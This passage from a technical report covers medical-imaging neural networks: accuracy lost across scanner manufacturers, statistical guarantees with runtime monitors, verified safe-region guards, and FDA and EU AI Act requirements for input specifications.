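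| Breast cancer stage, MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | Manufacturer "3" | 0.898 | 0.801 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | Manufacturer "5" | 0.917 | 0.880 |
| Virus-related throat cancer, CT | GE | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Virus-related throat cancer, CT | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.751 |

The loss for prostate scans is smaller in this comparison but still large. Two of the three exceptions also disappear. The breast network trained on Siemens scans did slightly better on GE scans than on Siemens scans, but the network trained on GE scans did better still. The same is true of the throat-cancer network trained on Toshiba scans. The small differences in the table could be due to chance, since results often varied by 0.05 or more between seeds. The groups may also differ in their patients and number of training scans.

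Nobody had verified these networks, so the study can't show how often scans fall outside a particular S. It shows that a hospital shouldn't assume that a result carries over to a new make of scanner, least of all for MRI. Guo and colleagues had already standardised the brightness and contrast of every image, so a monitor that checked only those would probably have missed the change of scanner. Adding random noise to the training images didn't help on the other manufacturer's scans either, which suggests that a noise ball around old scans describes such a change poorly.

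### Which guarantees are achievable?

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that guaranteeing no failures is infeasible in practice. Engineers can sometimes treat conventional safety software as "possibly perfect" because it has precise requirements. Neural networks usually lack such requirements, and their failures are too easy to find for engineers to treat them the same way. Exact verification also doesn't scale to large models, and nobody can foresee every input the environment will supply.

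The point about scale is the weakest. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that compute approximate bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons, but the 2021 work on MRI bias fields had already handled networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs. The point about the environment is much stronger, because a faster verifier doesn't help predict which scans will arrive. But that point doesn't rule out proving with certainty that a narrow property holds on the scans that pass an exact check. It is still uncertain how many scans will pass and whether the property is the one that matters to patients.

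Their alternative is a statistical guarantee for the network and a runtime monitor together:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here "error" is the probability that the system is wrong on a new input, ε is the highest acceptable error, and δ is the risk that the guarantee itself fails. They point out that a monitor that warned about every input would make any network safe but useless. The aim is a cautious monitor that still lets most inputs through.

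Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that records the network's internal features for known inputs, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new input if its features fall in a box where the network's decisions were good, and rejects it if they fall in a box where the decisions were bad. One calculation bounds the network's error within each box, and another bounds the share of future inputs that the monitor can't confidently place in a box. They leave combining the two calculations to future work.

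The amount of data could be a problem. They suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over a sample can be from the true average. If the network is right on 300 fresh scans in one box, the inequality gives an error of at most

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 300)) ≈ 7.1%

with 95% confidence. The exact calculation used above gives 1%. (The scans need to be fresh because the scans that shaped a positive box were chosen partly for the network's success on them.) But with 100 boxes, the risk of failure has to be divided among them, and showing an error below 1% in every box would take about 757 scans per box, or nearly 76,000 in total. If an average over all accepted scans is enough, 300 will do.

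### Verified regions as guards

Grese and Pasareanu's *Neural network verification for safety-critical applications* constructs regions and proves that the network gives a single label throughout each one. An algorithm first groups known inputs that share a label. Marabou then looks for the largest distance from each group's centre within which the network always gives that label. Grese and Pasareanu suggest that these "safe regions" could serve as run-time guards, or give a safety controller a measure of confidence in each prediction.

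The guard is easy to run because it only computes the distance from a new input to each centre and accepts the input if any distance is below the verified radius. An accepted input is certain to be in the specified set, so the bound on violations is zero. As with any ball around a known image, though, the proof shows only that the network labels inputs in the ball consistently, not that the label is correct.

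Their example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. Such a guard would reject nearly every patient's chest film, because new films lie outside the balls for which verifiers can complete a proof. Drawing the regions around activations in a late layer might let the guard accept more films, but the proof would then ignore the earlier layers, as it does with characterisers.

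Verifying a weaker property may also help. Grese and Pasareanu describe *targeted robustness*, which rules out one particular wrong answer, such as labelling a fast reaction as slow. A hospital could ask for proof that the network never labels films near one with a large collapsed lung as normal, while allowing it to confuse large and small collapses. The verified radius would be at least as large as for the stronger property, since any image that breaks the weaker property also breaks the stronger one.

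### What do regulators ask for?

The main American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft guidance dated 7 January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the intended use and the inputs and, where applicable, list compatible input devices and acquisition protocols. It also recommends that they describe any quality-control algorithms for the input data and explain how these fit the intended use.

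For validation, the FDA recommends tests on independent data, generally from sites that didn't contribute to development, with separate results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages or data collected with different equipment. It suggests three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. The evidence can come from bench or analytical studies, animal studies, clinical studies or a combination. The FDA doesn't list formal proof, but manufacturers may propose alternative approaches.

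AI-enabled medical devices can count as high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act. The political agreement of 7 May 2026 kept them in that category, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* then amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems in such products apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

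The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that the instructions for use must include, "when appropriate, specifications for the input data", taking the intended purpose into account. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures. This provision does not require a proof about the inputs.

A hospital can check a list of supported scanners and protocols to see which scans it may submit, but a verifier can't use the list as a precondition. To support such a list with a proof, a manufacturer would have to define S in numbers, then measure how often scans from every listed scanner and protocol fall outside S.
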